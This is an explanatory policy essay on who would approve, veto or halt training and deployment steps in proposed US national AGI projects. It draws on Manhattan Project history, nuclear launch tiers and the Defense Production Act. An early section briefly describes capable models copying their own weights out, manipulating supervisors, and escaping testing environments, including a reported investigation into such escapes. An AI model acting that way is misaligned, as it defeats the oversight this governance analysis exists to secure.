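# Who authorizes frontier training and deployment decisions in national AGI project proposals

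## Which decisions a national AGI project would have to authorize

A national AGI project is a single effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a national government runs, owns or directs through contracts. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work generally, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that level. Since 2024, a congressional commission and several researchers have published proposals for a US project, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The proposals differ on who would be in charge, and some name no one.

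As of December 2026, the United States has no national AGI project, and private companies train its most capable models. The Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders President Trump announced in October, comes closest in name. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups but has no statutory authority or budget. The "super intelligence" in its name is now the administration's ordinary term for AI of any kind, under a September 29 order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the phrase "artificial intelligence."

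### Why the decisions start before release

A frontier training run trains a model meant to be more capable than any before it. In pre-training, engineers pass a vast amount of text and other data through many thousands of specialized chips, often for months, while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. In post-training, further rounds on narrower data and practice tasks teach the model to follow instructions and work through long jobs. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

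In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a report on how a US government that had taken over AGI development might do it more safely, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that the law cannot wait until an AI model goes on sale, as it can with most products. Thieves can steal the weights of an unannounced model, and the developer's own staff can misuse it. A capable enough model might copy its weights to outside machines, manipulate its supervisors, or speed up AI research faster than people can follow, and some of this could happen before training ends. New abilities have surprised developers before, and future ones may appear suddenly. In 2025 the escape scenarios were mostly conjecture. Stan reports that by October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments, so at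 least a mild version of the problem had occurred.

### Seven decisions about one model

In a hypothetical national AGI project, someone would have to make at least the following decisions about a model, M, between the first plan and the first outside user.

1. Start training. The team has fixed M's design, data and computing budget and wants to begin pre-training. Refusing costs least at this point, because there are no weights yet to steal or misuse.
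2. Scale up. Early results look good, and the team asks for a much larger run. Counting chips is a poor way to measure "larger", since algorithms improve too. Developers therefore use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for those improvements: twice the computation with an algorithm twice as efficient makes a fourfold increase. The size of the step that triggers a review matters a good deal. In 2025, by Hastings-Woodhouse's account, OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold one. An eightfold scale-up would set off three rounds of testing under OpenAI's interval and one under either of the others.
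3. Begin post-training. M can continue a piece of text but is awkward to use. Post-training will make it useful, and may bring out abilities that the raw model barely showed. A developer can also spend a great deal of computation at this stage, in which case the scale-up decision comes round again inside it.
4. Deploy internally. The project's own researchers start using M, perhaps to write the code for its successor. No customer and no newspaper notices. Permission could cover some purposes and exclude others, so that M may work on security research, say, and not on making better models.
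5. Widen its permissions. Somebody wants to connect M to the internet, give it more computing power, or let it take certain decisions without a person checking. The weights stay exactly as they were and the danger changes anyway. Each request can look like a routine ticket to the IT department, which makes this the easiest of the seven to decide by accident.
6. Deploy externally. M goes to the public, to paying companies, to the armed forces or to an intelligence agency. These are very different recipients, and whoever may approve a public release need not be the person who may approve military use.
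7. Pause or resume. A test goes badly, or a rival government threatens an attack over the project. Someone must be able to stop a training run or withdraw M from use, and someone must later decide whether work starts again.

The authority to stop a run and the authority to restart it may belong to different people. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a junior engineer could stop a run at once, and the president could also order a stop. If staff triggered a pause and nobody at a lower level resolved it, a board would make the final decision on resuming. The reason for this difference is that a mistaken restart might do far more harm than a mistaken halt, which wastes some hours of computing. But a saboteur on the staff could also stop a run, so Hastings-Woodhouse asks for more senior approval the longer the pause goes on.

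### What "authority" can mean

For each decision, a person or body can have one of five kinds of authority. If they have the right to approve, the step can't happen without their consent. If they have a veto, they can forbid the step, but it goes ahead if they don't respond. The right to halt lets them stop work already under way. The right to advise means the person in charge must hear their opinion but can ignore it. The right to be informed means they must receive a report, but they may not be asked to respond.

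Official documents often blur the difference between overseeing a decision and authorizing it. Suppose the project's charter states that "the board oversees training". The training team is ready to start on Monday, and the board next meets on Thursday. That wording doesn't establish whether the team can start on Monday or must wait for the board's approval.

The word "oversees" in a project's charter could give a board any of five roles. Suppose a training run is ready to start on Monday and the board meets on Thursday. If the board must approve the run, the chips sit idle for three days. If it has a veto, the run starts on Monday unless members object over the weekend. If it can only halt runs, it can stop this one on Thursday, after three days of training. If it is advisory, it can send the project's director a memo raising concerns, which the director can disregard. If it only has a right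 to information, it learns from Thursday's papers that training has begun. The people who drafted the charter might not find out which role they had agreed to until the first serious disagreement.

Only approval, veto and halt are decision rights, in the sense of recognized authority to permit, forbid or stop a step. The proposals put them in several places:

- The president, who heads the executive branch and could decide in person or delegate.
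- The National Security Council, the president's forum of senior security officials, which exists to advise.
- A cabinet secretary, who runs a department such as Energy or Defense and answers to the president.
- A statutory board, a multi-member body whose powers Congress sets by law.
- Joint signatories, several named leaders who must all agree before a step goes ahead.
- Company leadership, meaning the chief executive or directors of the firm that does the work.

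A project could divide these decisions among several authorities. For example, a secretary might authorize training runs, a board might approve internal deployment, and the president might keep the power to halt the whole project.

### Nationalization, joint venture or contract

Which decisions need authorization depends largely on the project's legal form. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes three main routes. The government could nationalize the existing developers, build its own project from scratch, or enter a public-private partnership. In a looser version, the government would back one favored company.

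Under nationalization, the state owns the company, and the engineers' superiors answer through a chain of command to a secretary and finally to the president, unless Congress puts another body in between. A new government laboratory would work much the same way, but without the companies' existing staff and experience. In a joint venture, the state and the company share ownership, and the founding agreement has to specify who votes on what. President Trump floated something like this in June 2026, when he talked about making the AI companies "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Part-ownership would not by itself give the government much say. With a tenth of the shares and no special voting rights, it could collect dividends for years without being consulted about a training run.

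Under a defense contract, the company keeps its models and its managers, and the government pays for work and sets conditions, often about security. Barnett and Scher count this arrangement as "light-touch" government, outside a full national project, because chief executives or company boards stay in charge of development. The definition used here is wider and includes contracts through which the government directs the work. The extent of that direction depends on the contract's terms, and the company keeps any of the seven decisions that the contract doesn't cover.

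### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is the statute most often cited as a way for a president to do any of this without a new law. Congress passed it in 1950 to steer industry during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers, including the power to demand information, which President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training. The original Act also had a Title II, on requisitioning property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the Act no longer offers a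 way to seize a laboratory.

The dispute is over Title I. The government routinely uses it to get an existing product before other customers do. Title I also gives the president stronger powers to compel a capable company to accept a contract and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever terms he thinks the national defense needs. Read literally, the allocation power is very broad. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might direct so much of the country's computing power to the government's project that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, which would effectively ban rivals without the government taking ownership of any company. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

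There are serious doubts about this use of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War. Baker also doubts that the text lets the government order a product the company does not normally make, although some federal agencies have claimed that it does. The default regulation allows a company to reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear language from Congress before they accept that an agency has a vast new power. The Congressional Research Service notes that before using Title I, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that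 the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

These questions arose in practice in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have been making. Supplying the same Claude without the contractual limits is arguably a change in the terms of sale, and the breadth of the allocation power helps the government there. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude looks much more like ordering a new product. The government could still argue that retraining is covered because the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but courts might well reject that argument, and retraining also raises unsettled free-speech questions. No court ruled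 on either demand. As jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the government ended up designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

For a national project, that distinction means the Act would give a president a stronger legal basis for taking computing power away from the project's competitors than for forcing an unwilling company to do the project's work. Cloud companies already rent out computing power, so an order to rent it to the government first would cover an existing service. An order to train M would require a model that does not exist, which is where the statute is weakest. An unwilling company might still comply, because refusing an order carries criminal penalties.

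Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. They lapsed for a time in October and November 2025 and were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap bill, extended them to December 11. The bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

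Even on its broadest reading, the Act barely addresses the seven decisions. It gives the president powers over contracts and supplies, which the president can delegate. The contract would determine when M may move into post-training and who may connect it to the internet. If the president compelled a company to train M but omitted those terms, the company's managers would decide both matters.

### A question with no literature under it

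Researchers who study national projects have not got much further. Barnett and Scher's research agenda lists about 400 questions, including "What would/should leadership for a national AI project look like?", but it cites no earlier work on that question and does not explain why it matters. Many nearby questions come with references, and the question of how a project might absorb other developers gets a paragraph on its importance. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers a national project too dangerous to attempt and would prefer an international halt. They studied the idea anyway because they think the US government is likely to try it.

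The same gap appears near the end of their chapter on the project, where they imagine that the project has discovered that its own strategy is too dangerous. They ask what chain of command should detect and respond to the danger, and what authority different actors would have over a decision to change course. They also note that those in power may have to give up that power.

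## Who authorized decisions in the Manhattan Project and its nuclear successors

In the Manhattan Project, President Franklin Roosevelt decided whether the United States would build an atomic bomb, and General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, made most of the decisions about how to build it. No rule required the president to authorize each use of the bomb until August 10, 1945, after the Army Air Forces had already dropped two.

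### Roosevelt approves, Groves builds

Roosevelt agreed to fund uranium research in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to warn him that Germany might be working on a bomb. The initial funding was $6,000. Two years later Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, told Roosevelt that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling 2010), Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible, but only on research and development. Bush could find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but he needed further authorization from the president before starting production. Writers on AI would call this a checkpoint, a point in development that nobody may pass without approval.

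Roosevelt ran this system informally. In January 1942 he returned one of Bush's reports with an "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. By then a Top Policy Group of five was responsible for broad policy: Bush, his deputy James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. Most of them were also running the war. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account (online at Atomic Archive), Bush, Conant and five scientists and engineers actually directed the work.

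In September 1942 the Army put Groves in charge of the whole project. Bush, with Stimson's backing, set up a Military Policy Committee above Groves, made up of one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. Stimson had proposed seven or nine members. According to the encyclopedia article *Military Policy Committee*, Groves preferred three because he could keep three people well informed.

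The committee did make real decisions. On November 12, 1942, acting on advice from Groves and Conant, it cancelled one of the four methods of making bomb fuel and moved the other three to full-scale plants, skipping the pilot stage. On December 1, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, a day before the physicist Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on December 28, based on a report that Groves had drafted. Gosling calls that approval inevitable, given the many smaller commitments before it. The 1941 checkpoint remained in force, so Roosevelt could still have refused, but he would have had to undo a year of contracts and appointments.

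After that, Groves had very wide discretion. He controlled sites, contractors, security and the timetable, and Gosling notes that secrecy let him make decisions with little regard for normal politics as long as the White House backed him. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. DuPont also kept some discretion. Its engineers built spare capacity into the first large plutonium reactor at Hanford, Washington, over the objections of scientists who thought them too cautious. When the reactor unexpectedly shut down in September 1944, that spare capacity allowed engineers to make it work.

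Roosevelt also gave Britain a right to approve the bomb's use, which the Top Policy Group's scientists never had. In Quebec in August 1943, he and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. A British representative gave that consent on July 4, 1945, at a meeting of the joint committee that administered the agreement. The rule covered use and the sharing of information, so Britain could not have stopped the Americans from building more bombs. The two governments dropped the consent rule in January 1948.

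### The Interim Committee and the scientists who objected

Harry Truman became president on April 12, 1945, knowing almost nothing about the project. Stimson gave him a 45-minute briefing on April 25. In May, with Truman's approval, Stimson created the Interim Committee, which could only make recommendations, to advise on the wartime use of the bomb and on postwar policy. Wikipedia's *Interim Committee* lists eight members: Stimson, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, the future secretary of state James Byrnes, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, and Stimson's aide George Harrison. Four physicists, Fermi, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton, served on a separate Scientific Panel and could argue before the committee, but were not members of it.

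On May 31 Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on a city. The group discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration would waste the shock of a first attack. The committee recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson took that advice to Truman on June 6.

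Arthur Compton had meanwhile told his staff at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago about the committee's findings. A group of them under the physicist James Franck responded with the Franck Report, which argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited area would start an arms race that only international control could stop. The Scientific Panel considered the idea and concluded that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. Its members added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. On June 21 the Interim Committee sided with the panel. Bard changed his mind a few days later and wrote a memorandum asking for a warning to Japan, but the committee was only advisory, so his dissent could not delay the bombing.

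Leo Szilard, who had helped draft Einstein's letter in 1939, tried to reach the president directly. On July 17, 1945, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who sent it through the Army to Groves. Groves held it until August 1, then forwarded it to Stimson's office. There is no evidence that Truman saw it before the bombing.

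Officials with the power to reject the Franck Report considered it, but the Szilard petition probably received no such consideration. Both objections had to pass through officials who were already committed to using the bomb. A national AGI project with the same chain of command would have the same weakness, however much its leaders encouraged staff to speak up.

### From an open-ended order to presidential control

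General Thomas Handy, acting chief of staff while Marshall was at the Potsdam conference, issued the written order to drop the bomb. Handy (1945), in *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, wrote that he had the approval of the secretary of war and the chief of staff. Truman did not sign the order. Groves had drafted it, and he also co-led the group that chose the targets. The text in Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* provides for the first bomb and then for additional ones "as soon as made ready by the project staff," so in practice the pace of production would set the pace of the attacks.

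Truman later described the bombing as his own terrible decision. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), a commentary on the archival record, argues that he gave himself too much responsibility. Stimson, Groves and others had already judged that the United States would use the bomb as soon as it was ready, and Truman concurred. He did have a role in choosing targets, supporting Stimson's decision to remove Kyoto, the old capital, from the list. Prologue Magazine shows that the permission Truman wrote by hand at Potsdam concerned the public statement about the bomb rather than its use.

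On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first good weather after August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without "express authority from the President," according to *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (Marshall Foundation, 2023). Truman told his cabinet the same day that the atomic bombing would stop, according to *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (The President and the Bomb).

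Under the July order, atomic bombing would continue unless Truman intervened, so in effect he had a veto. From August 10, Marshall's note required Truman's approval before any more atomic bombs could be dropped.

*A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) traces today's presidential control of nuclear weapons to Truman's order, which Congress followed within a year with the Atomic Energy Act. The Act transferred the program from the Army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the bomb fuel and ran the plants, but it needed the president's express consent, obtained at least once a year, to make bombs. The president could also direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defense required. If the military objected to a commission action, the secretary of war or the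 navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

The commission managed production, while the president decided how much to produce and whether to hand weapons to the military. In 1948 the military asked for custody of the finished bombs, but Truman refused. According to the defense secretary's diary, he said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. But during the 1950s President Eisenhower transferred most of the stockpile to the military. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, and its regulatory work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

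Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, had recommended against a crash program, and three of the five commissioners had also opposed one. National Security Archive (2020) counts Truman's order among his fundamental decisions, along with the system of presidential control over nuclear use that still exists.

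### Three tiers for nuclear launches into space

For a long time these rules covered weapons and barely addressed dangerous experiments. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963) partly changed that. President Kennedy told agencies to notify his science adviser before any large experiment that might have significant or lasting effects on the environment, early enough for the White House to change, postpone or cancel it. Agencies had to give notice even if they were confident that fears about the experiment were unfounded. If the experiment might do significant or lasting harm, they needed Kennedy's approval in advance.

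In December 1977 President Carter extended the idea to spacecraft carrying nuclear material, in a directive usually called NSC/PD-25. Some probes travel too far from the sun to use solar panels, so they get their power from decaying plutonium, which a failed launch could scatter. According to Ambrose (2019), *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*, the directive in effect required presidential approval for every nuclear launch, with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as gatekeeper.

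That rule gave the president more decisions than the White House could seriously examine. Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues (2019), in *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise*, interviewed nearly 60 experts for OSTP. They found that approval took 6.5 years on average and, with planning for accidents, cost about $40 million per mission. A small heater with 2 grams of plutonium went through the same process as a generator with more than 3,000 grams. Nobody had told reviewers how much analysis was enough, so they continued until resources ran out. OSTP then had little time to read the results and was under pressure to approve the launch. Buenconsejo and colleagues call the president's approval a "functional formality." They found that the reviews were thorough and independent, and that some led to safer designs, but they could not tell whether the extra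 time and money had made missions safer.

The White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), known as NSPM-20, replaced the single authorization route with three tiers. One measure used to sort launches into tiers is the A2 value, the amount of a radioactive substance that international transport rules allow in an ordinary package. The other measures are in rem, a unit of radiation dose. An American gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

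| Tier | What puts a federal launch in this tier | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times the A2 value | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | More than 100,000 times the A2 value; or a Tier I launch with at least a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an accident that gives a member of the public 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent uranium-235) | Head of the sponsoring agency, after an interagency safety review |
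| III | At least a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an accident that gives a member of the public more than 25 rem; or a reactor that runs on any other nuclear fuel | The president, though the OSTP director may authorize non-defense launches |

The interagency board in Tier II has no vote on the launch. Its members come from the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA, and sometimes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They check the quality of the safety analysis and report any gaps. The agency head must consider their findings but may launch anyway. If national security requires it, the agency head can limit which members take part, after consulting the national security adviser. Tier III launches go through the same review. For commercial launches, the secretary of transportation grants the license in all three tiers.

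The threshold for involving the president is stricter than the memorandum's own safety guideline, which allows up to a 1-in-100,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem. A mission could be five times safer than the guideline requires and still need approval from the president or the OSTP director. This seems sensible, because it requires White House approval at risks well below the unacceptable level.

NSPM-20 covers only spacecraft, but it is a working example of tiered authorization, and it is fairly easy to imagine a similar system in an AGI project. A laboratory director could authorize small training runs, and the president could authorize the most dangerous ones. However, the danger of a training run is harder to measure than the danger of a launch. Rocket engineers have records of past launches and can test how plutonium containers survive a crash. AI developers could use effective compute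 as a rough equivalent of the A2 value, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that the relationship between computation and ability is poorly understood and that the science of evaluating models is still young. Nobody can yet credibly calculate whether a training run has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of ending in disaster.

The system's top level of authorization has had little use, even for spacecraft. The only US reactor launch known to the public was in 1965. A White House memorandum (2026) now directs NASA to have a lunar reactor ready for launch by 2030 and asks agencies to find efficiencies in safety analysis and launch approval, for instance by accepting one another's safety work.

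### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Control of nuclear weapons depends on the gap between building and using them, because a finished bomb can be stored for years. For a while, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had custody of the stored US weapons. A president who decides when weapons are transferred to the military has most of the important control over their use.

A model has no such gap, because theft, misuse and escape can all happen before release. The project could also give the military a copy of the model and keep working with the original. A rule that reserved "use" to the president would therefore cover external deployment but could miss every earlier decision, including whether to let a model help build its successor.

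The bomb program also had dangerous moments during development, and its leaders handled them informally. In 1942 Arthur Compton, a laboratory head, decided on his own to build Fermi's experimental reactor under the stands of a football field in Chicago. He didn't tell Groves or the project's scientific committee, who worried about a runaway chain reaction in a crowded city when they found out. Gosling reports that Groves, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and others took several days to satisfy themselves, correctly, that the danger was small, but their review began after construction had. At the first bomb test, in July 1945, Groves and Oppenheimer conferred in a bunker at 3:30 in the morning and decided to wait two hours for the rain to stop. Roosevelt's checkpoint covered production, and neither he nor Truman had a comparable rule for experiments.

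Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks earlier critics have paid too little attention to command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. On command and control, she contrasts a president, who can kill millions of people within half an hour, with the head of an AI company, who releases a model that other people may later use to cause harm on that scale. She also cites two other experts who argue that releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public has no nuclear equivalent.

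She does accept that the comparison holds in one respect, since both technologies can leave an enormous decision to one person and people object in both cases. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans polled are uneasy about sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

The best reply to Gibbons builds on that concession. Institutions can be comparable even when their technologies behave differently. In both bomb and model programs, someone has to decide who may approve a decision, who hears objections, and what happens if nobody responds. The nuclear record has useful evidence on all of these, such as Marshall's note of August 10. It also includes rules for hazardous activities short of using a bomb. Kennedy's memorandum required approval before an experiment began, which is much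 more like authorizing a training run than an air raid.

This reply explains who decides better than it explains when. Kennedy's rule came 18 years after Hiroshima and dealt with separate, visible experiments that an agency could describe in advance. An AI project would face many smaller decisions about permissions and internal use, often on the same day, and would learn what the model could do only during the work. The wartime structure is a particularly poor guide here because, if a government copied it closely, the president would approve the budget and the final use, and the project's director would decide nearly everything in between.

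## Two proposals that name no decision-maker: Situational Awareness and the 2024 congressional commission

The two best-known calls for a US national AGI project date from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one in June, and a commission that advises Congress on China made the other in November. Both took the Manhattan Project as a model, but neither said who would approve a training run.

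### Why Aschenbrenner distrusts a lone chief executive

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a series about how soon superintelligence might arrive and what would follow. In its fourth part, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thinks private companies cannot protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that competition would push them to race through the most dangerous period even if a short delay would make everyone safer. He expects regulation to be too slow because the critical year will feel more like fighting a war than setting standards.

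His other main argument is that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and democracies decided long ago that elected governments control the military. A chief executive with sole control of a superintelligence would have military power that no voter had granted, and might be able to overthrow the government. He adds in a footnote that such a coup wouldn't need the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then.

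Aschenbrenner also distrusts company boards. He says the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He doesn't name a company, but OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and Altman was back within days.

Aschenbrenner calls his case for the government Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician who trusted long-established institutions over new designs. The US military could already seize power, but laws, courts, elections and habits, including the readiness of generals to refuse an illegal order, have prevented this for a very long time. The US does not give private companies nuclear weapons to restrain the Pentagon.

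If superintelligence would be a decisive weapon, the case against letting a lone chief executive control it is strong. The case for the government's chain of command is weaker, partly because of Aschenbrenner's footnote. If AI can replace employees who might refuse to help a chief executive seize power, it can also replace officers and civil servants who might refuse to help a president. Much of the restraint he admires depends on a leader needing the cooperation of thousands of people, but his project would have a few hundred core researchers in a secure location and about a hundred million AI systems doing the work. Courts and Congress would still exist, but they couldn't restrain the project without knowing what it was doing.

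The comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar problem. A president can order their use without anyone else's approval, so an AGI project modeled on this would replace one person's command with another's. The president would at least be elected and removable, which is a real improvement. But the tested part of the nuclear system governs finished weapons and offers little guidance on development, which Groves largely controlled in the Manhattan Project.

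### What Aschenbrenner specifies

Aschenbrenner imagines a relationship between the government and the AI laboratories like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Defense contracts, or a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud companies, would make the work "functionally a project of the national security state." The laboratories would more or less voluntarily agree to merge. He allows that the government might instead take over the laboratories and put their researchers on the military payroll, but he doesn't expect it to.

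Situational Awareness says Congress would probably have to take part because the project would cost trillions of dollars and need checks and balances. A footnote says that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Most members of Congress didn't, but Vice President Wallace sat on its Top Policy Group. The footnote also suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. Situational Awareness doesn't list these officials or describe their powers.

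*Situational Awareness* says a little more about external deployment. The government would keep the military uses of superintelligence for itself, and companies could develop civilian uses once "the initial peril has passed." Somebody would have to declare that it had passed, and the companies and the government might well disagree about the date because a great deal of money would depend on it.

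Situational Awareness comes closest to assigning a decision right in a passage about allies. It suggests that a coalition of democracies might copy the Quebec Agreement and its rule of mutual consent. Applied to AI, that rule would give foreign governments a right to approve the use of superintelligence as a weapon, but the proposal gives no American official a defined right to approve its training.

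Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one. By that standard, Aschenbrenner writes in another footnote, his version of the project is "unprecedentedly privatized." The companies might hold the model weights, so the people at the top of his chain of command might not have physical control of the weights.

### A three-month delay with nobody to order it

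Aschenbrenner gives an example of the decisions he has in mind. The project is about to train its next generation of superintelligence, but some tests of whether the current models are under control look ambiguous, and there are a few warning signs. The project could delay the training run by three months to gain more confidence. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own AI research. Aschenbrenner asks whether the project should still wait.

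*Situational Awareness* leaves the question open, which is reasonable because the answer would depend on details that nobody has yet. It also doesn't say who would decide, only that the project will need a chain of command serious enough for tradeoffs like this one.

Suppose the project is a defense contract. The researchers, who know how worrying the test results are, report to the company's chief executive. The intelligence agencies, which know about the theft and how sure they are of it, report to the president and the defense secretary. Each side is likely to get a thin summary of what the other knows. If the chief executive wants to wait and the secretary wants to go ahead, the proposal does not specify who decides. Their positions could just as easily be reversed, with the secretary alarmed by the test results and the company convinced that they are noise.

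The theft doesn't clearly favor either of them. China's progress shortens the project's lead, which is a reason to hurry. But the thieves may still have access, in which case building a more capable model would give them something more valuable to steal.

The result of a deadlock would depend on whether the secretary had to approve the run or could only halt it. Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change drastically every week. At that speed, the default outcome will quite often take effect before anyone decides.

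The roles Situational Awareness gives Congress wouldn't do much to settle who can delay a run. Senate confirmation affects who becomes secretary, but not whether the secretary or the chief executive has that authority. Congress could cut off funding, but it rarely acts on funding within three months.

Near the end of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes the enormous job facing "whoever they put in charge of The Project," which suggests that he expects one person to run it. The photograph beside that passage shows two people, Oppenheimer and Groves. Everyone in the Manhattan Project knew that Groves, the general, outranked Oppenheimer, the scientist, but in a joint venture between the Pentagon and several companies, it might be unclear which of their counterparts was in charge.

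Aschenbrenner admits this part is missing. He asks how the checks and balances would work and what a sane chain of command would look like, and writes that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out." In a footnote, he asks the progress studies movement, whose members study why some research institutions succeed, to work on it. A year later, Barnett and Scher's research agenda still listed the question without an answer.

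Aschenbrenner's forecast isn't due until 2027 or 2028, but the political developments he predicted have mostly not happened so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the series against events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions Dubach examined had come true or were on course, but the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for the project.

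### The commission's two instructions to Congress

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The commission has 12 members and can only give advice. The top recommendation of the 32 in its 2024 report, as listed in USCC's *Recommendations*, is that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission's definition of AGI requires systems to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

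The commission then lists two actions for Congress. The first is to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, and the funding for them. MeriTalk quotes the contracts' stated aim, a pace and scale "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership." The second action, which Rinko (2024) also reports in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, is to direct the defense secretary to give AI projects a "DX rating."

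Under the regulations that implement the Defense Production Act's priority powers, a supplier must fill orders rated DO before ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX before both. The defense secretary reserves DX for the most urgent programs, such as nuclear missiles. If a chipmaker could deliver 10,000 processors in March and had orders for 30,000, the AGI project, with a DX rating, would get its processors in March and the other customers would wait. The secretary would have decided that the project got its processors first, but the rating would give the secretary no say in what the project did with them.

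The commission names an official only for a decision about supply. It doesn't say who would make any of the seven decisions about the hypothetical model M. The contracts would pay for M's training and the rating would speed up delivery of the hardware, but the commission doesn't say who would start the run, approve a larger one, or begin post-training. It also doesn't say who would let M work on its own successor, connect it to the internet, or hand it to the armed forces, and it doesn't mention stopping the work. The program's stated goal is for the United States to acquire AGI, but the commission doesn't say who would determine that this had happened.

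The commission makes no recommendation about testing the AGI, though in the same list it asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to look into the safety-testing certificates of consumer products and medical devices from China.

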